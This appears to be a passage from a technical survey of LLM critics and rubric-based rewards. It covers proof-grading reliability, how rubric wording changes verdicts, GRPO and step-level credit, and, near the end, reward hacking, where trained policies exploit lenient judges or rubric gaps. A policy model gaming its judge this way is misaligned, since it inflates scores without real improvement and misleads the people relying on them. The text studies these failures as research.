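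The marking scheme can cause such errors. Ma and colleagues had experts review schemes written by Gemini. The experts complained that these schemes usually gave partial credit for steps of the official solution. For one problem, the official human scheme instead gave credit for how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method. The experts' biggest complaint was that many of Gemini's schemes gave points just for stating a lemma or formula. A critic that follows such a scheme will over-score proofs that state the right lemmas or formulas without using them.

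Marks also depended on which model wrote the proof. All three critics that Ma and colleagues compared had their largest mean error on their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.99, while o3 under-scored its own by 0.37. These figures exaggerate the favouritism, because R1 over-scored Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own. After adjusting for each critic's overall leniency and for how much the three critics over-scored each model's proofs, Gemini gave its own proofs an extra 0.36 points, R1 0.23 and o3 0.18. Even o3 may therefore have favoured its own proofs slightly, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

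### Newer critics

Even with a marking scheme and a reference solution, newer models don't grade as reliably as experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and had people insert errors that should lose specific points, which produced 48 flawed proofs. Their main measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of kappa for marks on a scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of 2 points counts four times as much as a difference of 1. The kappa between two experts who marked the proofs was 0.76.

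When given both a reference solution and a marking scheme, all 14 models in the main comparison had agreement scores below 0.70. The best score without either document was 0.53. Providing both raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

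The results for four of the models, each with both documents and a majority vote over 16 runs, show how different critics can be with the same help:

| Critic | Agreement with experts | Average over-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 2.15 |

Of the four models, only V4 Flash, which flagged nearly all the clean solutions in the physics study, scored too low. The other three scored far too high, even though they had the same kinds of documents that removed o3's over-scoring in 2025.

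Part of the difference probably arises because people made these proofs by editing correct solutions. A critic that mainly compares a proof with the reference will find that they match nearly everywhere. The marking convention may matter too. Under Ospanov and colleagues' scheme, an error in a fundamental step also loses points at later checkpoints, whereas a critic that judges each checkpoint separately would still award those points. The same disagreement arises over accumulation errors in step labels.

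Ospanov and colleagues reduced the over-scoring by having the critic consider every possible mark. In their method, MABGrader, the model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, returning more often to the marks that have rated well. With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and its over-scoring fell to 0.34 points. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.57, but it went from over-scoring by 1.81 points to under-scoring by 0.98. V4 Flash hardly changed. The method needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade the first proof of a new theorem.

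## The wording and structure of grading criteria

Strict and flexible instructions produced different marks for the same proofs. Changing the definition of a criterion can also change the marks, even when the new definition seems to describe the same thing as the old one.

### Three definitions of an admission

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 12 open models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. The study kept the 10,276 whole reasoning traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether each trace admitted the hint's influence:

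| Classifier | What it counted as an admission | Traces counted |
|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | a phrase such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote of three language models | a matching phrase, or a majority vote if no phrase matched | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | the trace gives the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The second figure has to be at least as high as the first, because the vote can only add admissions. The third reflects a different definition of an admission. Suppose a trace mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and "also" arrives at B. The first two classifiers count this as an admission because the trace mentions the hint, but Claude doesn't because the trace presents the hint as incidental.

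Which verdict is right depends on the purpose of the grading. Counting mentions shows whether a reader could learn about the hint. Claude's definition is better for judging whether the trace gives the real reason for the answer, since a model that switched to the hinted answer probably didn't reach it independently.

The choice of definition also affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and vote (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

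Different definitions don't explain every disagreement, though. A trace that gives the hint as a reason must also mention it, so any trace that meets Claude's definition should also meet the looser one. But in 722 of the 2,768 cases where Claude disagreed with the patterns and vote, only Claude found an admission. In each of those cases, at least one of the two must have been wrong by its own standard. For example, in one trace the model chose the answer that best fitted the "expected format", and Claude took this as a reference to a hint in the question's metadata. The study has no human labels to settle such cases.

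### One overall score or many criteria

A critic that gives one overall score has to decide which qualities matter and how much. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with grading against a list of separate criteria. In its benchmark, LEGIT, a model reads the facts of a Korean court case, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. The critic grades the whole trace.

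The rubric comes from the court's own judgment. A language model extracts the issues that the parties disputed, and the critic gives two verdicts on each: whether the trace raised the issue, and whether it reached the court's conclusion. For *N* issues, the score out of 10 is

5 × (order correct) + (2/*N*) × (issues raised) + (3/*N*) × (issues raised and decided correctly)

One case concerned a life insurance claim. Its three issues were whether the insurer owed payment, whether the death was sudden and accidental, and whether it had an external cause. A trace that predicts the right order but raises and correctly decides only the first and third issues scores 5 + 4/3 + 2 = 8.33.

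For comparison, the same ten critics gave each trace an overall score from 0 to 10. They received the full text of the court's judgment and descriptions of what 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. Agreement between critics, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was higher with the issue rubric for every critic.

Two groups of lawyers also applied the issue rubric, and their scores agreed at an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini critics agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and the smallest Gemma model at 0.20. The lawyers did not use the 0-to-10 scale, so the study doesn't show whether the issue rubric brought the critics closer to expert judgement than that scale did.

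The scoring formula may account for some of the higher agreement. Half the points depend on whether the predicted order matches the court's, which is easy to check. The version of alpha used here squares differences between scores, so a disagreement about the order counts as 5², or 25. In a case with six issues, a disagreement about one issue counts as at most (5/6)², or 0.69. Alpha can therefore be high when critics agree on the order, even if they often disagree about the issues.

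Agreement on individual issues was weaker. In the conference version, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) classified each verdict as not raised, raised but decided wrongly, or raised and decided correctly. The F1 score, averaged equally over the three labels, was 71% between the two groups of lawyers and 62% between lawyers and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The critics were usually more lenient than the lawyers because they mistook similar legal concepts for the same one.

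### Splitting a compound criterion

Separate criteria work best when each one has a single clear answer. Suppose a rubric for the pens problem gives 2 points if a step "states the formula and justifies its use". A model writes, "Final price = 0.9 × 17 = 15.30." This step states a formula but doesn't explain where the 0.9 comes from. A lenient critic might accept it and a strict one reject it:

| Criterion | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
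|---|---|---|
| States the formula and justifies its use (2 points) | 2 | 0 |
| States a formula for the discounted price (1 point) | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the price is multiplied by 0.9 (1 point) | 0 | 0 |

With the two separate criteria, both critics give the step one point. They no longer have to decide how to treat a criterion that is half met.

Splitting a criterion can also make one critic's scores more stable across runs. If the critic accepts a half-met two-point criterion on half of its runs, it gives 0 and 2 equally often, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If it instead judges two one-point criteria separately and gets each verdict right 95% of the time, independently, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to 0.31.

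However, splitting a criterion in two changes what earns points. A strict critic that gave nothing for an unexplained formula now gives half the points. Half credit would be wrong for a requirement such as "checks the patient's identity and the dose before ordering the drug", where both checks are necessary. The critic can still judge the two parts of such a requirement separately, and a program can award the points only if both are met.

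Splitting a criterion can also change how much it counts toward the score. If a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and its author splits one into two, each with full weight, that requirement's share of the score rises from 25% to 40%.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that critics sometimes accepted partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, even though the test set left out criteria that combined several independent conditions. Critics also added requirements of their own, such as particular wording. The test set, RuVerBench, contains 1,615 verdicts on research agents' reports and 843 on coding agents' trajectories. Each item pairs one report or trajectory with one criterion and a human yes-or-no label.

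A critic can miss one kind of failure because the assistant behaved well in another way. In one example, simplified from a real case, a user asked for a secret key. The assistant refused to reveal it, but in refusing, it quoted a hidden rule that it had been told not to mention. The criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and the critic marked this criterion as met because the assistant had protected the key.

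Given one well-defined criterion at a time, the strongest critics did about as well as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and GPT-5.4 had 89.4% on coding trajectories, compared with 94.5% and 90.5% for the human annotators. (The final labels came from settling those annotators' disagreements, which gives the annotators an advantage.)

### One call for all criteria or one call each

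A critic can judge all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. In a single call, it usually writes its assessments one after another, so each depends on the earlier ones as well as the prompt. For example, if the critic has just criticized a response for lacking sources, it may also judge the explanation more harshly.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often verdicts change between the two methods. The same critics graded whole responses both ways, with up to ten criteria per response:

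| Critic | Benchmark and scale | Verdicts unchanged | Responses with every verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HealthBench, yes or no | 88.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | ResearchQA, 0 to 4 | 72.0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | FLASK, 1 to 5 | 70.1% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench, yes or no | 73.3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ResearchQA, 0 to 4 | 71.1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FLASK, 1 to 5 | 60.9% | 24% |

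Random variation doesn't explain these changes, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. Even a small change rate per verdict can produce a figure as low as Qwen3-32B's 36%. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, only 30% of responses would keep all ten.

Judging criteria together rather than separately changed scores more when there were more criteria. On ResearchQA, it moved Qwen3-32B's scores by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 points with eight. Shuffling the criteria left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for only 26% of responses, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for only 20%.

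Scoring criteria together instead of separately can change the individual scores without changing their total. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B gave a response 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality in separate calls, but 4 and 2 in a single call. A developer using the single-call scores to decide what to improve would see a weakness in factuality that the separate scores didn't show.

The study looked for a cause by measuring attention in Qwen3-14B. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes, and it can be measured in shares that add up to 100%. While the model wrote its second assessment, an average of 17% of its attention went to the first. This fell to 5% after the model was trained to match the verdicts it gave when judging each criterion separately, and its verdict on each criterion also depended less on the others. These results fit the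 explanation that earlier assessments influence later ones, though the attention measurements cover only ten examples.

These results show that the two methods are inconsistent, but not which is more accurate. Agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench gives a rough indication. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more with separate calls (83.0%) than with a single call (81.5%). But Qwen3-8B agreed more when it judged everything in a single call (77.3%, against 72.9% with separate calls), and so did Llama 3.1 8B.

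RuVerBench has human labels, so it offers a better test. Using a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues gave six critics several criteria per call. On coding trajectories, every critic became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. The trajectories averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the reports 7,100. Judging several criteria together may therefore reduce accuracy more when the evidence for each is scattered through a long record.

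Human graders have long had the same problem. A general impression of an essay influences their scores for its separate qualities, which examiners call the *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in LLM critics by testing whether their sub-scores for an essay were too high or too low together. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect. Trained human raters also show it, and in a matched comparison no critic showed clearly more of it than the more affected human rater.

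Grading criteria in separate calls does not remove errors that critics share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Each of the 5,003 test items paired a criterion with a whole response, such as an essay or dialogue. The decision models read all the criteria at once, while the language models were tested both that way and with separate calls. Under both methods, the paper concluded that each decision model could often replace a language model, since its accuracy was significantly lower in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

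Individual verdicts may still have changed, but this suggests that the number of calls matters less for comparing critics' average accuracy on short texts. A large gap between critics and people also remained with separate calls. On chatbot replies, the three language models and one decision model, Jev, agreed with one another at an average weighted kappa of 0.66, but with the human labels at 0.31.

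The wording of the rubrics may contribute to that gap. The human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the critics received rewritten criteria. If the raters shared a convention that the criteria left out, such as overlooking small grammatical slips, all the critics could be too harsh in the same way. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, the language models gave lower scores on average than the raters.

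### Predicting the verdict without the response

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well a criterion's text predicts a critic's verdict. The critic, Qwen2.5 7B, graded whole responses to medical conversations in HealthBench. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the critic's verdicts from the criteria alone.

On criteria kept out of training, the classifier's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which of four models wrote the responses, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Criteria that the critic judged unmet contained words such as "not" and "fails" more often and tended to be longer.

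This could mean that the critic reacts to the wording of a criterion instead of checking the response, or that some criteria are harder to meet. The text of an exam question helps predict how many students will get it right, even if the examiner marks every answer perfectly. Similarly, fewer responses will give an exact drug dose than will recommend seeing a doctor.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which difficulty couldn't explain the result. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The critic judged both responses correctly in 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. In the other 44.4%, it gave both the same verdict. Its paired discrimination was 0.377 − 0.178 = 0.20, which is better than guessing but poor.

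They also kept the response and reversed the criterion. The critic changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of responses by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. This test is harder to interpret because a response can fail both versions. A response that gives no dose, for example, meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose". For Gemma's responses, the critic judged both versions unmet in 82.4% of pairs.

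The critic was a small model from 2024. An equally small model wrote the altered responses and criteria, which the researchers inspected. The results are a reason to test a critic with matched pairs before relying on its verdicts, but they are weak evidence about current frontier models.

### What separate criteria can miss

A critic can't credit what its rubric leaves out, and complete rubrics are hard to write. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a language model generate criteria for reviewing documents in company acquisitions. On four test tasks, the full pool of generated criteria covered 87.6% of the criteria that experts had written. But the 60 criteria that an automatic method ranked highest covered only 34.9%, even though the experts' rubrics were of similar length, with 58 to 73 criteria.

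The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it could select several versions of a common requirement and miss a rare but important one. A different set of 60 criteria could have covered everything the full pool did, but finding it required the experts' rubrics. The same language model generated the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts', without a human check, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

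LEGIT has a related limitation. Its issues come from the court's judgment, so a trace gets no credit for a sound argument that the parties never made, and it can lose points for leaving out a bad one that they did. In a sample of 306 issues from the training data, Lee and colleagues found that 5.2% were claims with no support in the facts of the case.

Specific criteria are easy to check, but, like marking schemes, they can exclude valid methods, such as discounting the pens and the book separately. The criterion "Finds the discounted price by a valid method" would allow that approach, but the critic would then have to judge whether the method is valid. More general wording allows methods that the criterion's author didn't foresee, but it also gives critics more to disagree about.

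A list of criteria can miss inconsistencies between the steps of a solution. Suppose a solution finds the full price of 17, takes 10% of 18 as the discount, and then states a total of 15.30. It could meet three criteria for finding 17, calculating a 10% discount and reaching the right total. A fourth criterion, such as "each step uses the values found earlier", would catch the contradiction, but the critic would have to read the whole solution to apply it.

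Judging related criteria together could help, since assessing one may draw attention to evidence that matters for another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that its method doesn't distinguish this useful influence from harmful influence between criteria.

### Testing the wording on labelled examples

No wording works best for every critic. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a flexible one that accepted equivalent wording and a strict one that required explicit and complete satisfaction. These are the changes in balanced accuracy on coding trajectories, in percentage points, with the strongest critic first:

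| Critic | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The sample contained only about 170 coding verdicts, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. Kimi, the strongest of the six critics, had the second-largest change, which doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker critics are more sensitive to the prompt. The clearer pattern is that strict instructions helped the two weakest critics, perhaps because those critics had been too lenient. On research reports, neither prompt changed any critic's accuracy by more than 4 points.

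Rewording a rubric can change which of two critics is stricter. Sunkavalli had 11 critics grade essays with an original rubric and a paraphrase of it. In Portuguese, about 94% of pairs of critics kept the same order of strictness, but in English only 78% did. A developer who rewrites the criteria should therefore measure a critic's strictness again.

Comparing a critic's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to adjust the critic's scores and correct most of the error that such an adjustment could remove. In the worst case, a critic was so strict that it failed 56% of the essays that should have passed, and the adjustment lowered this to 10%. The adjustment could not correct disagreements about which essays were better.

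## Turning rubric scores into training rewards for steps

A critic that is too strict by a constant amount does little harm in training, because the usual training method only uses differences between answers to the same problem. In this method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a problem and a critic or an answer check scores each one. A program then converts each score *r<sub>i</sub>* into an *advantage*:

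*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean score and σ is its standard deviation, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the critic takes 0.2 off every score, μ also falls by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same.

### A weighted rubric as a reward

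Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a prompted critic, graded whole responses. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

*r* = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

The verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

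A rubric for the pens problem might have three criteria. The last column grades the solution that gives 12 + 5 as 18:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the full price, 17 | 1.0 | not met |
| Takes 10% off its full price | 0.7 | met |
| Ends with a total | 0.3 | met |

*r* = (0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5

An answer that finds 17 and stops there would also score 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because meeting easier criteria can make up for missing a critical one.

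Some rubrics also list faults to penalize. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points for each fault and raises any negative total to 0, while *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives points for each fault avoided. With GRPO, this choice rarely matters because the two scores differ only by a constant shift and a constant factor, which the advantage formula removes. The exception is when the first method raises several negative totals to 0, which makes them equal.

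### One score for good and bad steps

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the pens problem and they score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415, so the answer with the wrong sum has an advantage of (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.415 = 0.30. GRPO therefore makes all of its tokens more likely, including "12 + 5 = 18". If the other answers had scored well enough to raise the mean above 0.5, GRPO would have made them all less likely, including the correct "3 × 4 = 12".

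Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single score for a whole solution would misjudge a step. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% correct in solutions with a wrong answer. The second figure is generous because they told the judge to assume that earlier steps were correct, so a step that carried forward an earlier error could count as correct.

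These misplaced rewards also partly cancel out over many samples. Answers that contain "12 + 5 = 18" should score worse on average than answers that contain "12 + 5 = 17", so GRPO should eventually discourage the bad sum. A single score mostly makes learning slower and noisier, but the reward won't discourage errors that don't lower the score.

### Giving each step its own credit

Xie and colleagues' method adds a separate reward for each step:

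1. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, then compares its correct and incorrect solutions to write a rubric. The criteria describe steps a solution should contain, mistakes to avoid and optional insights.
2. The policy writes several solutions with numbered steps.
3. A prompted critic, gpt-oss-20B, reads each whole solution. For every criterion, it decides whether the solution matches the description and which step the criterion concerns.
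4. A program adds up the credit for each step. The recommended steps share 0.8 points, the insights share 1.0 and the mistakes share −1.0.
5. The program compares each step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other solutions, using the same formula as GRPO.
6. It adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the answer check, but only for that step's tokens.

Suppose two of four solutions to the pens problem write 17 in step 2 and earn 0.4 for it, while the other two write 18 and earn nothing. The mean credit is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so step 2 gets +1 in the first two solutions and −1 in the others. All four solutions get step 1 right, so its rubric part is 0. The answer check also contributes +1 to every token of the two correct solutions and −1 to every token of the others:

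| | Advantage for step 1 | Advantage for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with 17 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Solutions with 18 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The correct step 1 still has a negative advantage in the solutions with 18, although the method penalizes the wrong step more heavily.

Matching steps by number is also crude. Step 2 is an addition in some solutions but not in one that discounts the pens and the book separately, so comparing the credit for those two steps means little.

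### Gains and ablations

The figures below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that here rewards only final answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric, credit for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Rewarding final answers produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. Assigning credit to individual steps added about 3 points compared with using the same rubric and critic to give each solution one score.

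Xie and colleagues found that the 8B model gained most on benchmarks with longer solutions, as expected if step credit helps locate errors. The 32B model fit this pattern less well. It gained 0.8 points on AIME 2025, where solutions averaged 3.6 steps, but 6.6 points on Minerva, where they averaged 1.6.

How the method assigned credit mattered more than what the rubric contained. With credit assigned to individual steps, the 8B model still averaged 70.9% to 72.0% accuracy when the rubric had only one type of criterion, higher than it averaged with the full rubric and one score per solution.

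In another ablation, Xie and colleagues merged the answer check and the rubric into one number per solution and applied it only to steps that had received rubric scores. This variant reached 72.1%, almost as high as the full method. As described, it gives good and bad steps in the same solution the same reward, so rewarding them differently may account for little of the gain.

Without a comparison of each step across solutions, accuracy fell to 56.8%, because criteria that every solution met still earned a reward. The policy learned to put all its reasoning into a single step, which received all the credit.

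Step credit may also have improved the reasoning itself. On AIME 2025, 14 of the 8B model's 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 when it was trained with one score per solution, but this sample is small. In a larger sample, the share of solutions that kept revisiting the same work fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues consider such loops a form of reward hacking.

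### Does the credit reach the right step?

The method relies on the critic to judge each criterion and find the step it concerns. To test the critic, two of the paper's authors independently graded 664 criteria from 100 solutions written during training. The critic agreed with them on 89.3% of the verdicts (kappa 0.76). When both the critic and the humans named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the critic matched the humans on both verdict and step for about 72% of the criteria.

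The critic was much more consistent with itself than with people. When it graded ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time and its choices of step agreed 99.7% of the time. Its disagreements with people about steps are therefore mostly systematic, so averaging repeated runs would not remove them. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable, since a criterion can concern more than one step.

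Changing the critic lowered the gain but didn't eliminate it. The 8B policy reached 70.9% with Qwen3-30B as the critic and 71.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

### When nearly every answer gets the top score

GRPO can't learn from a critic that gives every answer the same score. If four answers all score 1.0, the mean is also 1.0 and every advantage is

(1.0 − 1.0) / σ = 0

This is appropriate when the answers are equally good. But a lenient critic can give the same top score to answers that differ in quality, a problem called *saturation*.

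Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a policy to write reasoning traces for coding problems. A second model, which is not updated during training, uses each trace to write the program. Half of the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the whole trace, multiplied by how much the trace improves the second model's success rate.

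Qwen2.5 7B scored the quality of 600 traces using a rubric and gave 573 of them the top score. At that rate, if scores were independent, all the traces in a group of eight would get the top score 69% of the time (0.955⁸). In those groups, the quality score could not rank the traces, but the test results and the measured improvement still could.

Han and colleagues also trained a reward model to rank good traces above versions with planted errors. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 7B policy:

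| Training reward | HumanEval | Average of four coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.9% | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 70.1% | 52.3% |
| With the prompted critic | 67.1% | 51.5% |
| With the trained reward model | 72.6% | 54.9% |

After training with the prompted critic, the policy solved only three fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems than before, and its scores on the other three benchmarks rose. On average, adding the trained reward model improved on training with tests alone, but adding the prompted critic did not.

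Ranking traces was not enough by itself, though. When Han and colleagues kept the trained reward model but stopped multiplying its score by the measured improvement, the average fell to 51.6%.

Near-ties can do more harm than ties. Suppose the reward is just a critic's score, and the critic gives seven answers 1.0 and an eighth 0.9. The eighth answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65. It would be practically the same if its score were 0.99 or 0.2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. A trivial or random difference can therefore affect training as much as a serious error.

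*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives this amplification of small differences as a reason to use yes-or-no criteria, which are easier to judge consistently than a scale. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) supports this choice for whole research reports, where critics agreed less with each other and with experts on "partially satisfied" verdicts. But yes-or-no verdicts produce more ties. Replacing each verdict with the critic's probability of "yes" may not help much, because confident critics give probabilities close to 0 or 1, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

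### Step rewards for agents

*CM2* found a disadvantage of step rewards when training an agent to use tools. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each turn of a conversation. After every step, a prompted 30-billion-parameter critic read the run so far and marked which items the agent had satisfied. Zhang and colleagues then tried assigning credit to individual steps, to turns or to the whole trajectory.

Step rewards produced the fastest improvement at first, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely than with turn rewards. With trajectory rewards, the model improved most slowly at first but kept improving. Zhang and colleagues think finer rewards expose training to the critic's random errors more often, while adding up the credit over a trajectory averages many of them out.

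This seems to contradict the gains from step credit in mathematics, but the settings are very different. A language model partly simulated the agent's tools, which added noise, and the critic had many more chances to err in the agent's conversations than in a mathematical solution of a few steps.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens without requiring the critic to name a step. It has a frozen copy of the original policy judge each whole response, then uses the gradients of the verdict to estimate how much each token contributed and divides the reward accordingly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 on ResearchQA with this method, compared with 65.9 with one reward per response.

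### Changing the rubric or the critic

More specific rubrics can improve step rewards, but the evidence comes with a complication. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, used GPT-5-mini as a prompted critic in two ways. In the baseline, it scored individual steps without specific rubrics. In their own method, it scored larger subgoals from 0 to 3, using a rubric for the skill involved, such as drawing a conclusion from a bound. The critic's share of the reward is its weight in the table, and the rest came from the final answer:

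| Training of Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 43.3% |
| Steps, no skill rubrics | 92.3% | 51.7% |
| Subgoals with skill rubrics, weight 0.1 | 92.1% | 51.7% |
| Subgoals with skill rubrics, weight 0.3 | 95.8% | 63.3% |
| Subgoals with skill rubrics, weight 0.5 | 91.0% | 51.7% |
| Subgoals with skill rubrics, weight 0.7 | 82.7% | 33.4% |

The skill rubrics beat the baseline only at a weight of 0.3, the setting Jiang and Ferraro report as their main result. At 0.7, training made the model worse than it was before. The method also changed the unit from steps to subgoals and adjusted the critic's scores to match past success rates, so the rubrics may not account for the whole gain.

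Gunjal and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though for whole responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations with different information for the critic, then tested it on 1,000 held-out ones:

| What the critic used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
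| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer helped even when it reached the critic only through the rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies, so part of the gain may be specific to how it grades.

The choice of critic also affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on rubric scores for whole responses from five different critics, and the resulting policies had substantially different test scores. Averaging the critics' scores did no better than the best single critic. The policy improved further when the researchers gave more weight to confident critics and left out responses on which the critics strongly disagreed.

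## How a policy exploits its judge and its rubric

A policy trained on rubric scores can raise its proxy reward without improving, which is called *reward hacking*. This can happen because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters, so that an answer meets the criteria and is still worse.

Suppose a rubric for the pens problem includes the criterion "Finds the full price, 17". One policy writes "First we find the full price of all the items" and never gives a number. If the judge credits this, it has made a mistake that a better judge would avoid. Another policy works out 15.30 correctly, then adds a page of advice about discounts, some of it false. Its answer meets every criterion, so even a perfect judge would give it full marks unless the rubric were improved.

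The main studies of these failures score whole responses to medical and scientific questions, not reasoning steps. The mechanism should carry over to steps, since it requires only a critic with regular mistakes or blind spots and a policy that gets more reward by finding them. The rates measured for steps may be quite different, though. Step scores also have an added weakness because the policy decides where one step ends and the next begins.

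### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to assign rewards in one run and a strong judge, gpt-oss-120B, in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

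On answers from the untrained model, gpt-oss-120B matched the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

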